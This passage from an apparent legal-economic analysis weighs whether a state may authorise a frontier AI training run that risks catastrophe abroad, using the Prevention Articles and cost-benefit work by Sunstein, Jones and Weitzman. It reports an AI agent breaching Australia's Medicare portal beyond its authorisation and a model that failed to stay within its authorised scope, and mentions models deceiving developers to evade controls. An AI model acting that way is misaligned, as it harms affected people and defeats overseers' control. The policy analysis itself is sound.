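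A and B would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe almost entirely from opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38 per cent.

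A would quote the superforecasters, and B would quote the researchers. Both studies predate the 2026 incidents, and neither estimated the risk from a single training run. Even the lowest estimate is high enough to count as a low probability of disastrous harm under Article 2, so B is entitled to consultations. But A can't work out from these estimates how much to concede.

### Repair and insurance

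Factor (a) also covers whether harm can be repaired, which depends heavily on the kind of harm. Services Australia's staff were fixing the portal within days of reading OpenAI's email. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, money could restore the computers and compensate some of the patients, but nobody could repair the deaths from a pandemic.

Even small losses may go uncompensated. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences.

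An injured person in B might sue in A's courts, but the law there could be just as uncertain. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on an October discussion of this problem in Washington. A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The panellists thought liability might be hard to establish where no person intended what the agent did. On 1 October, two senators had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make developers and businesses liable when their agents hack something. Dickinson Wright notes that one large AI provider was making its business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes. That term wouldn't bind a bystander in B, but it could leave the victim with a defendant who has less money.

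The Washington panel also considered mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. That law requires operators of American nuclear reactors to buy insurance and to contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, together worth roughly $16 billion. B could reasonably ask for a similar scheme that also pays foreign victims. It would help after a regional power failure, for example, but would do almost nothing after a catastrophe, so A could not count it as a means of repairing the worst harm.

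### Where the environmental factor fits poorly

Factor (c), which the Commission wrote for the environment, adds little here. A training run's direct environmental effects come mainly from the electricity and water that data centres use. Apart from greenhouse gases, most of these effects stay in A. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australia wants data centres to supply their own energy and cap their water use, but those rules would apply only to data centres in Australia. An engineered pathogen could kill livestock and wild animals in B, though the human deaths would matter far more in the consultations.

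Factor (c) would interest B mostly because the Commission used it to introduce precaution. B could argue that the same precaution should protect people as well as wetlands. A could object that Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration covers only environmental degradation. A is right about the wording, but the objection wouldn't help it much, because due diligence already requires a state to act on plausible signs of danger, and the 2026 incidents surely qualify.

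### What A stands to gain

Factor (b) is probably A's strongest ground. People and companies value the technology enough to pay for it. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year. Reuters, also citing a source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion in July. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported. This spending is a cost rather than a benefit, but it suggests how much the companies expect to earn.

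Measured productivity gains are less impressive. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

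Both governments could find forecasts that support their positions. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent over a similar period. The two forecasts measure somewhat different things, but if A relied on the first and B on the second, A would claim a benefit roughly ten times as large as the one B accepted.

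B's best answer is that most of these gains don't depend on the new run. If A delays the run for six months, people can keep using existing models. A loses six months of the new model's advantage over them, and nobody has measured that advantage.

A could reply that the newest systems may be the ones that make discoveries. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, although it warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. If a similar model found a treatment for a common cancer, a six-month delay could lead to many deaths. This is A's best argument against a delay, but A would need evidence that its developer's model was likely to find such treatments. The argument doesn't apply to containment or notice, since neither would keep anyone from using the model for medicine.

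A would also have to subtract the harm AI does at home. Factor (b) refers to "overall advantages of a social, economic and technical character", which suggests a net figure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The articles exclude economic harm of this kind from the damage B can complain about, but A should still count jobs lost to AI on its own territory if it counts the jobs AI creates there.

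Article 10's wording omits military advantage. State A would probably still cite its lead over rivals as another relevant circumstance, but State B has no obvious reason to accept a greater risk so that A can be more powerful.

### Gains that reach other states

Gains in B fall outside factor (b), so A could raise them only as a further circumstance, but they may be considerable. Anthropic's Economic Index found in 2025 that Australians used Claude about four times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict. A might ask why B wants protection from a technology its own people use so heavily.

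B's government might have encouraged them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) describes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese trying to attract AI investment while calling for responsible development. He told the UN in September, "We can't ignore AI or prevent it". But a country can want a product and still object to how the manufacturer tests it, just as a country that imports medicines can complain about pollution from the factory.

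The argument from shared benefits is also stronger for some countries than for others. In the same index, Nigeria's use of Claude was only about a fifth of what one would expect from its population. If Nigeria joined the consultations, A would find it much harder to claim that Nigerians' gains already compensated them for the risk.

Better cyber defence is the benefit most relevant to B's complaint. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a software weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics. A could argue that B's hospitals need the strongest models to find weaknesses before attackers do. B could answer that AI shortened that time. Both points are true, and they support giving B's defenders early access to the model more than releasing it quickly to everyone.

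### Who should pay

Factor (d) would come up when B asked for outside testing. B could offer to pay for some of it, but its budget would be tiny compared with the developer's. The ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* compares the budgets of several public institutes with industry spending. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.4 million over four years, Canada's has around A$50 million over five, and Singapore spends around A$11 million a year. Britain allocated far more to its institute, around A$460 million, in a 2025 spending review. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, which averages more per day than Australia's institute will receive in four years.

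This comparison helps B because it makes it hard for A to claim that its developer can't afford evaluators, and it shows that B could not oversee the run by itself. B may still owe part of the cost. It could fund tests that A's evaluators might not think to run, such as tests in B's own languages or on copies of its hospital software. It could also staff a contact point around the clock and replace its old web portals.

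A must take some measures whether or not B contributes to their cost. If the developer can isolate its training environment and monitor the model live, Article 3 probably requires A to make it do so, because these measures are affordable and the danger has already materialised several times. The same goes for prompt notice, which costs almost nothing to give.

A would have a better argument about B's computers. The Medicare portal was old, and Services Australia checked its inbox for security tips only once a day. B should protect its systems from ordinary criminals anyway, so it seems fair that B pays for that. But if A's developer creates a new kind of attacker, the developer should probably pay some of the extra cost under the polluter-pays principle. Experts told TimesLIVE that Australia may require AI companies to contribute to testing public-facing websites.

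Access may be more useful to B than money. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October a bipartisan Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. The committee also wanted Australia to let companies train new models there only if security agencies get early access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships with large Australian data centres that were awaiting government clearance in September. A country with land, electricity and customers could offer such approvals in return for stronger precautions, but a small poor country could not, which is a reason for affected states to negotiate together.

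### What restraint costs

Under factor (e), A would claim that B's requests could make the developer's business unviable. Several companies tested that claim in 2026 by slowing themselves down.

In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training and tool use for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

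None of this seems to have threatened OpenAI's survival. On 29 September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If investors were willing to invest at that valuation during a pause and after a cancelled release, A could not say that a few weeks of restraint make frontier AI unviable.

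A could still argue that a six-month delay is different. OpenAI kept selling its existing models and could choose when to resume. Some competitors continued, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, so OpenAI may have lost customers even though no published figure yet shows it. A smaller developer with one product and less cash might not survive six months. The evidence therefore supports B on the cost of short pauses that respond to a specific problem, but it is much weaker evidence about the cost of a long delay fixed in advance.

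Factor (e) also requires the states to look for alternatives. Moving the run elsewhere would not help B, since an agent in another country could reach B's computers just as easily. A slower run with tests between stages would delay the finished model, but it would help more because the developer could stop if a test revealed a dangerous ability.

A could also replace the general-purpose model with narrower systems. In its 2001 text, issued by the United Nations, the Commission refers to an alternative that reaches "the same or comparable results" with no risk or much lower risk. Whether narrow AI does so depends on the benefit A claimed under factor (b). If A relied on new medicines, B could point to AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot browse the internet. If A relied on automating office work, a narrow system would be a poor replacement. A therefore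 can't use medical research to show that the run is important and then reject alternatives because they can't automate office work. Narrow systems also carry risks, since one that designs proteins might help somebody design a toxin.

Some proposed treaties would allow these alternatives. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, would prohibit superintelligence for twenty years but allow useful narrower systems. A 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and allow smaller ones, some under monitoring. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is estimated to have exceeded that limit, so A would object that it would have to give up far more than one run. No government has adopted either proposal. They show that a state could accept limits without giving up AI altogether, but they don't show that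 the remaining systems would be worth nearly as much to A.

### Whose standards apply

Several existing rules are close enough to compare under factor (f).

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Main requirements | Limits for B's purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Depends on placing a model on the EU market, so it is weaker for a model still in training |
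| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports go to authorities in the United States |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Not yet in force |
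| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary and legally unenforceable |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Security assessment for some public services | Exclude development that a company does not offer to the Chinese public |

Rules on particular uses of AI are not really comparable, because they don't address containing a model during training. Examples include Illinois's limits on AI in hiring and therapy and China's July 2026 rules on humanlike AI companions.

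California's law is the closest match, but it probably would not have helped Australia. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that copies aggregate health data would usually meet neither test. B could cite the law to show that reporting within days is practical, but it would need to ask for a wider definition of an incident.

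The White House accord strengthens B's case for outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, so in late 2026 most of the leading American companies had accepted external auditors in principle. Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A could not easily call B's request extreme. Article 14 allows A to withhold trade secrets and military information, but requires it to provide as much information as it can in the circumstances. Evaluators could report their conclusions to B without handing over the model.

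### Can B demand more than it requires at home?

A would ask what B requires of its own companies. If B were Australia, its answer would have been embarrassing in September 2026. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times, "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models". The Shepparton News reported that the government had changed its approach from mandatory guardrails to updating existing laws.

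It changed course again after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the Guardian, lists six duties that the government will consider imposing on AI companies. They would have to:

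- keep safety controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessments of their models
- publish safety frameworks
- respond to changes in standards and rules

The review also proposed considering a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent a model's harmful acts.

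These were still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that the review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements, without creating a new duty or setting a start date. The government wanted to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. If a state in this position demanded such reporting from A, A could fairly reply that the state had only promised to require it at home.

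The Commission partly agrees with A. It thought it might be unreasonable to hold a state of origin to a much higher standard than the affected state applies, but added that this factor "is not in itself conclusive". In its example, a highly developed state of origin with stricter regulations than its neighbour would apply its own. If A were the United States, however, most of the strict rules would come from individual states such as California and New York, and a developer elsewhere might escape some of them.

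B also has an excuse for having few rules on frontier training, since it has no frontier developer to regulate. International practice can supply the missing standards, so B could ask for outside testing before its own law required any, provided it would accept the same condition for a training run on its own territory.

B's request for notice within 72 hours has firmer support. TimesLIVE reports that new Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and New York chose the same period for AI incidents. B would be asking A's developer to meet a deadline that an Australian bank or hospital might already face. The six-month delay lacks this support because none of the rules in the table makes a developer wait a fixed period before training.

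### What B could expect to get

B should get containment and notice. Factors (a), (d) and (e) all support this, since the danger is already real, the measures exist, and they cost little compared with the developer's budget. The deadline also matches practice elsewhere, and B's lack of AI laws barely matters. If A refused, B could argue that A had breached its duty of due diligence, not just that it had weighed the factors badly.

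Outside testing is likely but less certain. Developers' habit of judging their own models, which falls under factor (a), favours it, and so do companies' pledges. A's concern about secrets is legitimate, but it affects how the evaluators work and what they tell B more than whether A lets them in. B's willingness to pay for extra tests could make a difference.

The factors conflict over the delay. The importance of the activity and the absence of any comparable standard support A. The severity of the worst harm, the impossibility of repairing it, and some evidence that short pauses are affordable support B. The two governments can't yet assess what would matter most: the chance that this particular run leads to catastrophe, the value the new model would add to existing ones, and the cost of a six-month pause. On this evidence, A could refuse a fixed delay without obviously acting unreasonably.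 A would have a harder time refusing a pause that began only if the evaluators found the model escaping its controls, since OpenAI stopped a run for much the same reason in September 2026.

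## Can the benefits and the risks be compared in numbers?

State A and State B had no common unit for comparing the growth they might lose through a six-month delay with the deaths it might prevent. Economists would convert both into money and multiply each possible outcome by its probability to get its expected value. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million factory fire has an expected cost of $10,000. To do the same for deaths, a government first has to put a price on the risk of dying.

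### The price of a small risk

American regulators price the risk of death mostly from market evidence, as Sunstein (2005) explains. If people demand $60 to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, 100,000 of them will receive $6 million in total, and on average one will die. Economists call the $6 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, and regulators don't claim that anyone would agree to die for that sum. Charles Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American agencies now routinely use $10 million or more.

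Poorer people have less money to spend on avoiding the same risk, so the figure is usually lower in poor countries. A government that used national figures would count a death in Nigeria as a smaller loss than a death in Australia. B could hardly accept that method in good faith if poorer neighbours were also taking part in the negotiations.

Sunstein defends the use of these prices most firmly where informed people pay the full cost of their own protection. If they value a safer water supply at $60 a year, a rule that makes them pay $100 leaves them worse off. This defence is weaker between A and B, because B's people would get the protection while A's developer paid for most of it. Sunstein also accepts that people may have a right not to face risks above a certain level, no matter how little they could pay to avoid them.

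### Potential and actual compensation

Suppose a project in state A earns $10 billion and does $4 billion of damage in state B. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because A gains enough to compensate B and still profit. The project passes even if A never pays B. If A does pay B $5 billion, both states are better off, and the project also passes the stricter Pareto test, which requires that nobody end up worse off.

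Sunstein calls the Kaldor-Hicks test far more controversial than the Pareto test, because a policy can pass it and still leave some people worse off. He adds that money is an imperfect measure of welfare, since a poor person may suffer more from losing $100 than a rich person enjoys gaining $200. Within one country, the government can tax the winners to help the losers, and the losers can vote against it if it doesn't. But B's people can't vote in A, and no world treasury taxes A's winners to help B's losers. The case for relying on potential compensation is therefore weaker between states than within one.

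### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. State A gains $1 trillion a year for ten years from frontier AI, or $10 trillion in total. There are 7.9 billion people abroad, and A values each of their lives at $2 million. For simplicity, the example doesn't discount later gains or losses.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 1 per cent of the people abroad, or 79 million. If each life is valued at $2 million, the loss would be $158 trillion. A's gain of $10 trillion equals the expected loss when the probability of catastrophe is 10/158, or about 6.3 per cent. Below that probability, the project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. At that probability, A would be accepting 5 million expected deaths abroad.

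If the catastrophe would kill everyone abroad, the loss rises to $15,800 trillion and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 1,580. Expected deaths at that probability are still 5 million, because $10 trillion is still divided by $2 million. Such a catastrophe would probably kill A's own people too, which would lower the break-even probability a little further.

The value of a life changes the answer a great deal.

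| Value of each life | Break-even probability if 1% die | Break-even probability if everyone abroad dies |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | None: A's gain exceeds the loss even if the catastrophe is certain | About 1 in 40 |
| $2 million | 6.3% | About 1 in 1,580 |
| $10 million | 1.3% | About 1 in 7,900 |

According to Sunstein, Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, used the lowest value, $50,000, in a 2004 book on catastrophes. Posner assumed that people would pay very little to avoid tiny risks, and he chose a low figure to be cautious, since he was arguing against a dangerous experiment. If A used the same figure, it would justify killing 79 million people for certain.

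The share of the gains that reaches other states doesn't affect the Kaldor-Hicks total. If A's project produces $10 trillion and 10 per cent of it goes abroad, the world still breaks even at a risk of 6.3 per cent. But people abroad receive only $1 trillion, so they break even at about 0.6 per cent. They break even at 3.2 per cent if they receive half the gains, and any risk leaves them worse off if they receive nothing.

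Suppose the probability of a disaster is 3 per cent, a disaster would kill 79 million people, and 10 per cent of the gains go abroad. The expected loss is about $4.7 trillion, and the project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because its total gains exceed that loss by more than $5 trillion. The affected states together gain $1 trillion and bear the expected loss of $4.7 trillion. If they shared the gains and the danger equally, none of them would agree to the project.

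The value of a statistical life probably understates the objection of people abroad. At the overall break-even point, each of them faces a 1 in 1,580 chance of being killed. That is more than 60 times the risk in Sunstein's example, and people tend to demand more compensation per unit of risk as the risk grows. The value of a statistical life also excludes the loss of a country's institutions and of the generations that would have followed.

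### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) replaces the fixed price per life with a model of how people value wealth and survival. Jones, a Stanford economist, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everybody. In the simplest version of the model, each year of use raises consumption by about 10 per cent and carries a fixed chance of human extinction.

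In Jones's model, society should continue developing AI as long as the yearly chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is smaller than the growth rate. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, and 10 per cent growth outweighs it. At a 2 per cent chance, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, and society should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both probabilities as illustrations.

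As people get richer, they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose by dying. At a 1 per cent yearly risk, society should stop developing AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

| When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
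|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Both rows assume the same AI and the same danger. In the first, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while in the second they would stop after less than five years.

In Jones's second version, AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. The highest acceptable risk is about 35 per cent under the first assumption, 4.9 per cent under the second and 1.9 per cent under the third. Under the last two assumptions, making the AI more productive doesn't raise the acceptable risk much, because both limit how good a year of life can be. Under the second, a year at today's American living standard is worth 6 units on Jones's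 scale, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would provide some of that last unit anyway, so even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify a risk of only about 7 per cent.

Under the first assumption there is no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature prefers the other assumptions. If those are right, A can't justify a very dangerous project just by forecasting faster growth.

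### Whose welfare the model counts

Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive now and in the future, as a utilitarian planner would. In his model, everyone gets the same growth and faces the same danger. The model has no states, so it can't represent a country that takes most of the gains while others share the risk.

His rule can still be applied to two countries separately. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is 1 per cent, and both countries are as rich as the United States. For each of them, the risk is then worth taking only if AI adds more than 6 per cent a year to growth. If it adds 10 per cent in country A but only 3 per cent in country B, A should continue and B should want to stop.

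A poorer country might side with A. Under Jones's middle assumption, a year of life in a country with half of American consumption is worth only 2.5 years of consumption, so 3 per cent growth would be enough. Jones notes that poor people should be more willing to gamble for a much better living standard. A could fairly use this point to justify exposing them to danger only if the growth reached them.

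The original model also gives society no way to make the AI safer first. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while the risk can still fall. An online extension of his paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause. A version published in August 2025 corrects an error in the extension's code and finds that a pause is the best choice in some cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a wider set of scenarios for growth and extinction.

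Other economists disagree about whether danger is a reason to slow down. Acemoglu and Lensman, whom Jones cites, find that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that faster growth may sometimes be safer, because it could shorten the period in which humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Their argument gives A some support, but only if A spends its new wealth on safety.

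### How much to spend on prevention

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. This question is closer to what A and B would discuss under Article 9.

Jones starts from the fact that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Avoiding a larger risk of death, 1 per cent, is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. That is more than the average American produces in a year. He admits that the analogy has limits and that the response to Covid-19 may not have been the right size.

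In Jones's model, people choose how much to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away. The best amount depends on the product of three things: how effective the spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives. Using cautious figures for all three, Jones estimates it at roughly 1.8 per cent of national output a year.

His main case gives a much higher figure. He assumes that the risk is 1 per cent, that society could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share is 8.3 per cent.

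Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or the money did little good. Gilson (2026) reported that in January 2026 Jones still said he couldn't give an exact figure.

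The weak point is effectiveness, because no study has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety work removes, and a developer could reasonably object to paying for measures that don't work. But the result still counts against A's claims under factor (e) about the cost of prevention. One per cent of American output is roughly $290 billion a year, far more than B was asking A's developer to spend.

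These calculations count only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of all future generations, since that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people today.

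Jones's main case also leaves out foreigners. On his figures, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. In the invented example, at $2 million per life, it is worth another $158 trillion to the 7.9 billion people abroad. A US government that counted only Americans would therefore leave out more than four-fifths of the benefit of prevention. Jones sees a similar problem with AI companies, whose actions have "huge externalities" that they have little reason to consider.

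### Unknown probabilities

All these calculations require a probability, which for catastrophes is often a guess. Sunstein recounts how Posner weighed the costs and benefits of a particle accelerator at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Posner guessed at the benefits, put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million (apparently per year), and valued the human race at $600 trillion. Including the risk of disaster turned a net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. If he had guessed 1 in 20 million, the accelerator would still have shown a net benefit. Posner called the probability arbitrary.

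Sunstein separates risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Someone can always name a probability, but he thinks it isn't credible unless a theory or repeated experience supports it.

A break-even calculation simplifies the comparison, because A and B need to agree only on whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the break-even point. In the invented example, that point is about 0.06 per cent for extinction. The lowest estimate discussed earlier, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, is about six times as high, though it covers all AI until 2100. If A's $10 trillion came from the whole of that development, the expected harm would outweigh the benefit even on that estimate. For the smaller catastrophe, the break-even point is 6.3 per cent, and the estimates don't settle whether the probability is above or below it.

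Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that ignorance itself should make people more cautious. We learn a good deal from experience about ordinary outcomes but very little about extreme ones. If analysts allow for that ignorance, the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its severity increases. The harm rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected loss grows without limit unless the analyst caps it, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

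Extinction puts a limit on how much people can lose, but Weitzman argues that the analyst must still decide how bad extinction would be, and that the result depends heavily on this choice. He imagined a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If society values its survival at 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, it should give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to avoid that chance. If it values survival at 100 times, which is close to the ordinary value of a statistical life, it should give up about a third.

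In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes but thought none of them nearly as critical as climate change. He explained this view only for genetically modified crops and asteroids, arguing that evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations and that astronomers know a lot about asteroids' orbits. We have neither kind of reassurance about AI, which makes it look more like his climate case.

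He acknowledged that the theorem, taken literally, might stop all progress, and that it doesn't show how much caution is enough. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technical version. For A and B, the useful idea is that an analyst shouldn't drop the worst outcomes merely because their probabilities are small and hard to estimate.

### Planning for the worst case

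Sunstein criticizes the usual precautionary principle because precautions create risks too. For example, banning the insecticide DDT protects birds but can leave poor countries with more malaria. A government that refused every risk would have to reject every option, including doing nothing.

*Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2005) proposes a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can assign. Under this principle, governments should identify the worst possible result of each option and may do best to choose the one whose worst result is least bad, a rule known as maximin. If the worst result of A's training run is extinction and the worst result of cancelling it is ten years of slower growth, A should cancel under maximin.

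A could reply that some probabilities are small enough to ignore, and that a government that applied maximin to every imaginable disaster would never build anything. Sunstein's conditions partly answer this, since he doesn't recommend maximin for ordinary risks. A stronger reply is that if A stops and a less careful rival builds the same system, extinction is the worst result of both choices, so maximin doesn't favour either. The same is true if AI might prevent some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. The principle therefore works better for a precaution that several states adopt together than for one state's decision to stop alone.

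When harm would be irreversible, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) suggests accepting some loss to keep one's options open. Delaying the training run keeps A's options open, because A can start it in six months but can't undo an extinction. The loss is whatever A and others forgo while they wait.

### The price of a six-month delay

In the invented example, a six-month delay costs A at most half a year's gain, or $0.5 trillion, which equals the value of 250,000 lives at $2 million each. If the danger is a catastrophe that kills 79 million people, the benefit of the delay covers its cost when the delay lowers the probability of the catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points. If the danger is the death of everyone abroad, lowering the probability by about 1 in 32,000 is enough.

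A's best argument against a delay was that faster progress could save lives, and Jones finds that saving lives matters more than any amount of wealth. If AI halved the death rate, and so doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model, the acceptable one-time risk of extinction would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent under his middle assumption. The value of longer life falls more slowly than that of extra consumption, and he describes longer life as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

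The calculation for a delay changes just as much. About 60 million people die each year. If A's model immediately halved that number worldwide, a six-month delay would result in about 15 million deaths that the model would have prevented. To save as many lives, the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. That is roughly 60 times the reduction needed when A loses only money.

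However, Jones assumed, rather than forecast, that mortality would halve. Discoveries would also need trials, factories and doctors before they helped patients. If the cures reached only A's citizens, the lives saved would be a small fraction of 15 million, while people everywhere would still bear the risk.

Jones's calculation also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He concedes that many people think extinction is worse, since it leaves no survivors to rebuild and have children.

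### Paying for the risk in advance

Nobody could pay compensation after extinction, so A would have to pay people in advance. At the break-even point in the invented example, each person abroad would want about $1,266 to accept a 1 in 1,580 chance of death, and paying all 7.9 billion of them would use up A's whole gain. If the probability were half as high, A could pay each of them $633 and keep $5 trillion. The project would then leave everyone better off in expectation, provided they accepted the price.

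Some would not. A person who values her life at $10 million would want five times as much, and another might refuse to sell at any price. Their governments could accept on their behalf, as the Dutch government accepted the terms for French salt in the Rhine. But a few governments might hold out for more than they needed to offset the risk, as the Commission feared states would if they had a veto. Even so, if A says its gains are large enough to compensate everyone, B can fairly ask why A doesn't offer compensation.

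### What arithmetic adds to an equitable balance

When states weigh the Article 10 factors, numbers are most useful for limited questions. A and B could use them to rank preventive measures, find out how effective a delay would have to be, or work out a fair payment.

Numerical comparisons can also reveal double standards. If A accepted a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone abroad to gain $10 trillion, it would value each foreign life at less than about $127,000. If A were the United States, its government would have to explain why its own agencies value a life at $10 million at home.

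Adding up benefits and risks can't settle whether A may make the choice for B's people. The Kaldor-Hicks test gives the same result whether the affected states agree, object or never hear about the project, so a favourable result can't replace the consultations that the Prevention Articles require. The result also doesn't show how much weight the law gives to a gain in one country when the project could kill people in another.

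## Could large economic benefits make it lawful to expose other states to catastrophe?

No court has decided this question. It matters most when a serious risk remains after every known precaution has been taken. Suppose State A's developer has adopted every safeguard that anyone can suggest, and independent evaluators still estimate a 1 per cent chance that the new model will kill tens of millions of people abroad. A expects to gain trillions of dollars from the model. State B cannot ask for better containment, so it asks A to refuse authorisation.

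The two governments disagree about the purpose of the balance in Article 10. A holds the balancing view, which is that the balance helps determine whether a state may impose a risk at all, so a large enough benefit makes the risk lawful. B holds the fixed-duty view, which is that Article 3 requires the same prevention however much A gains, and governments weigh the factors only to choose among measures that satisfy that duty.

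For a pesticide plant, the two views usually lead to similar results because some affordable tank or basin will satisfy both. They differ when no measure can make the activity safe enough. Even if due diligence sets a minimum standard that no benefit can lower, it is still an open question whether that standard can ever require a state to prohibit an activity.

### Support for each view

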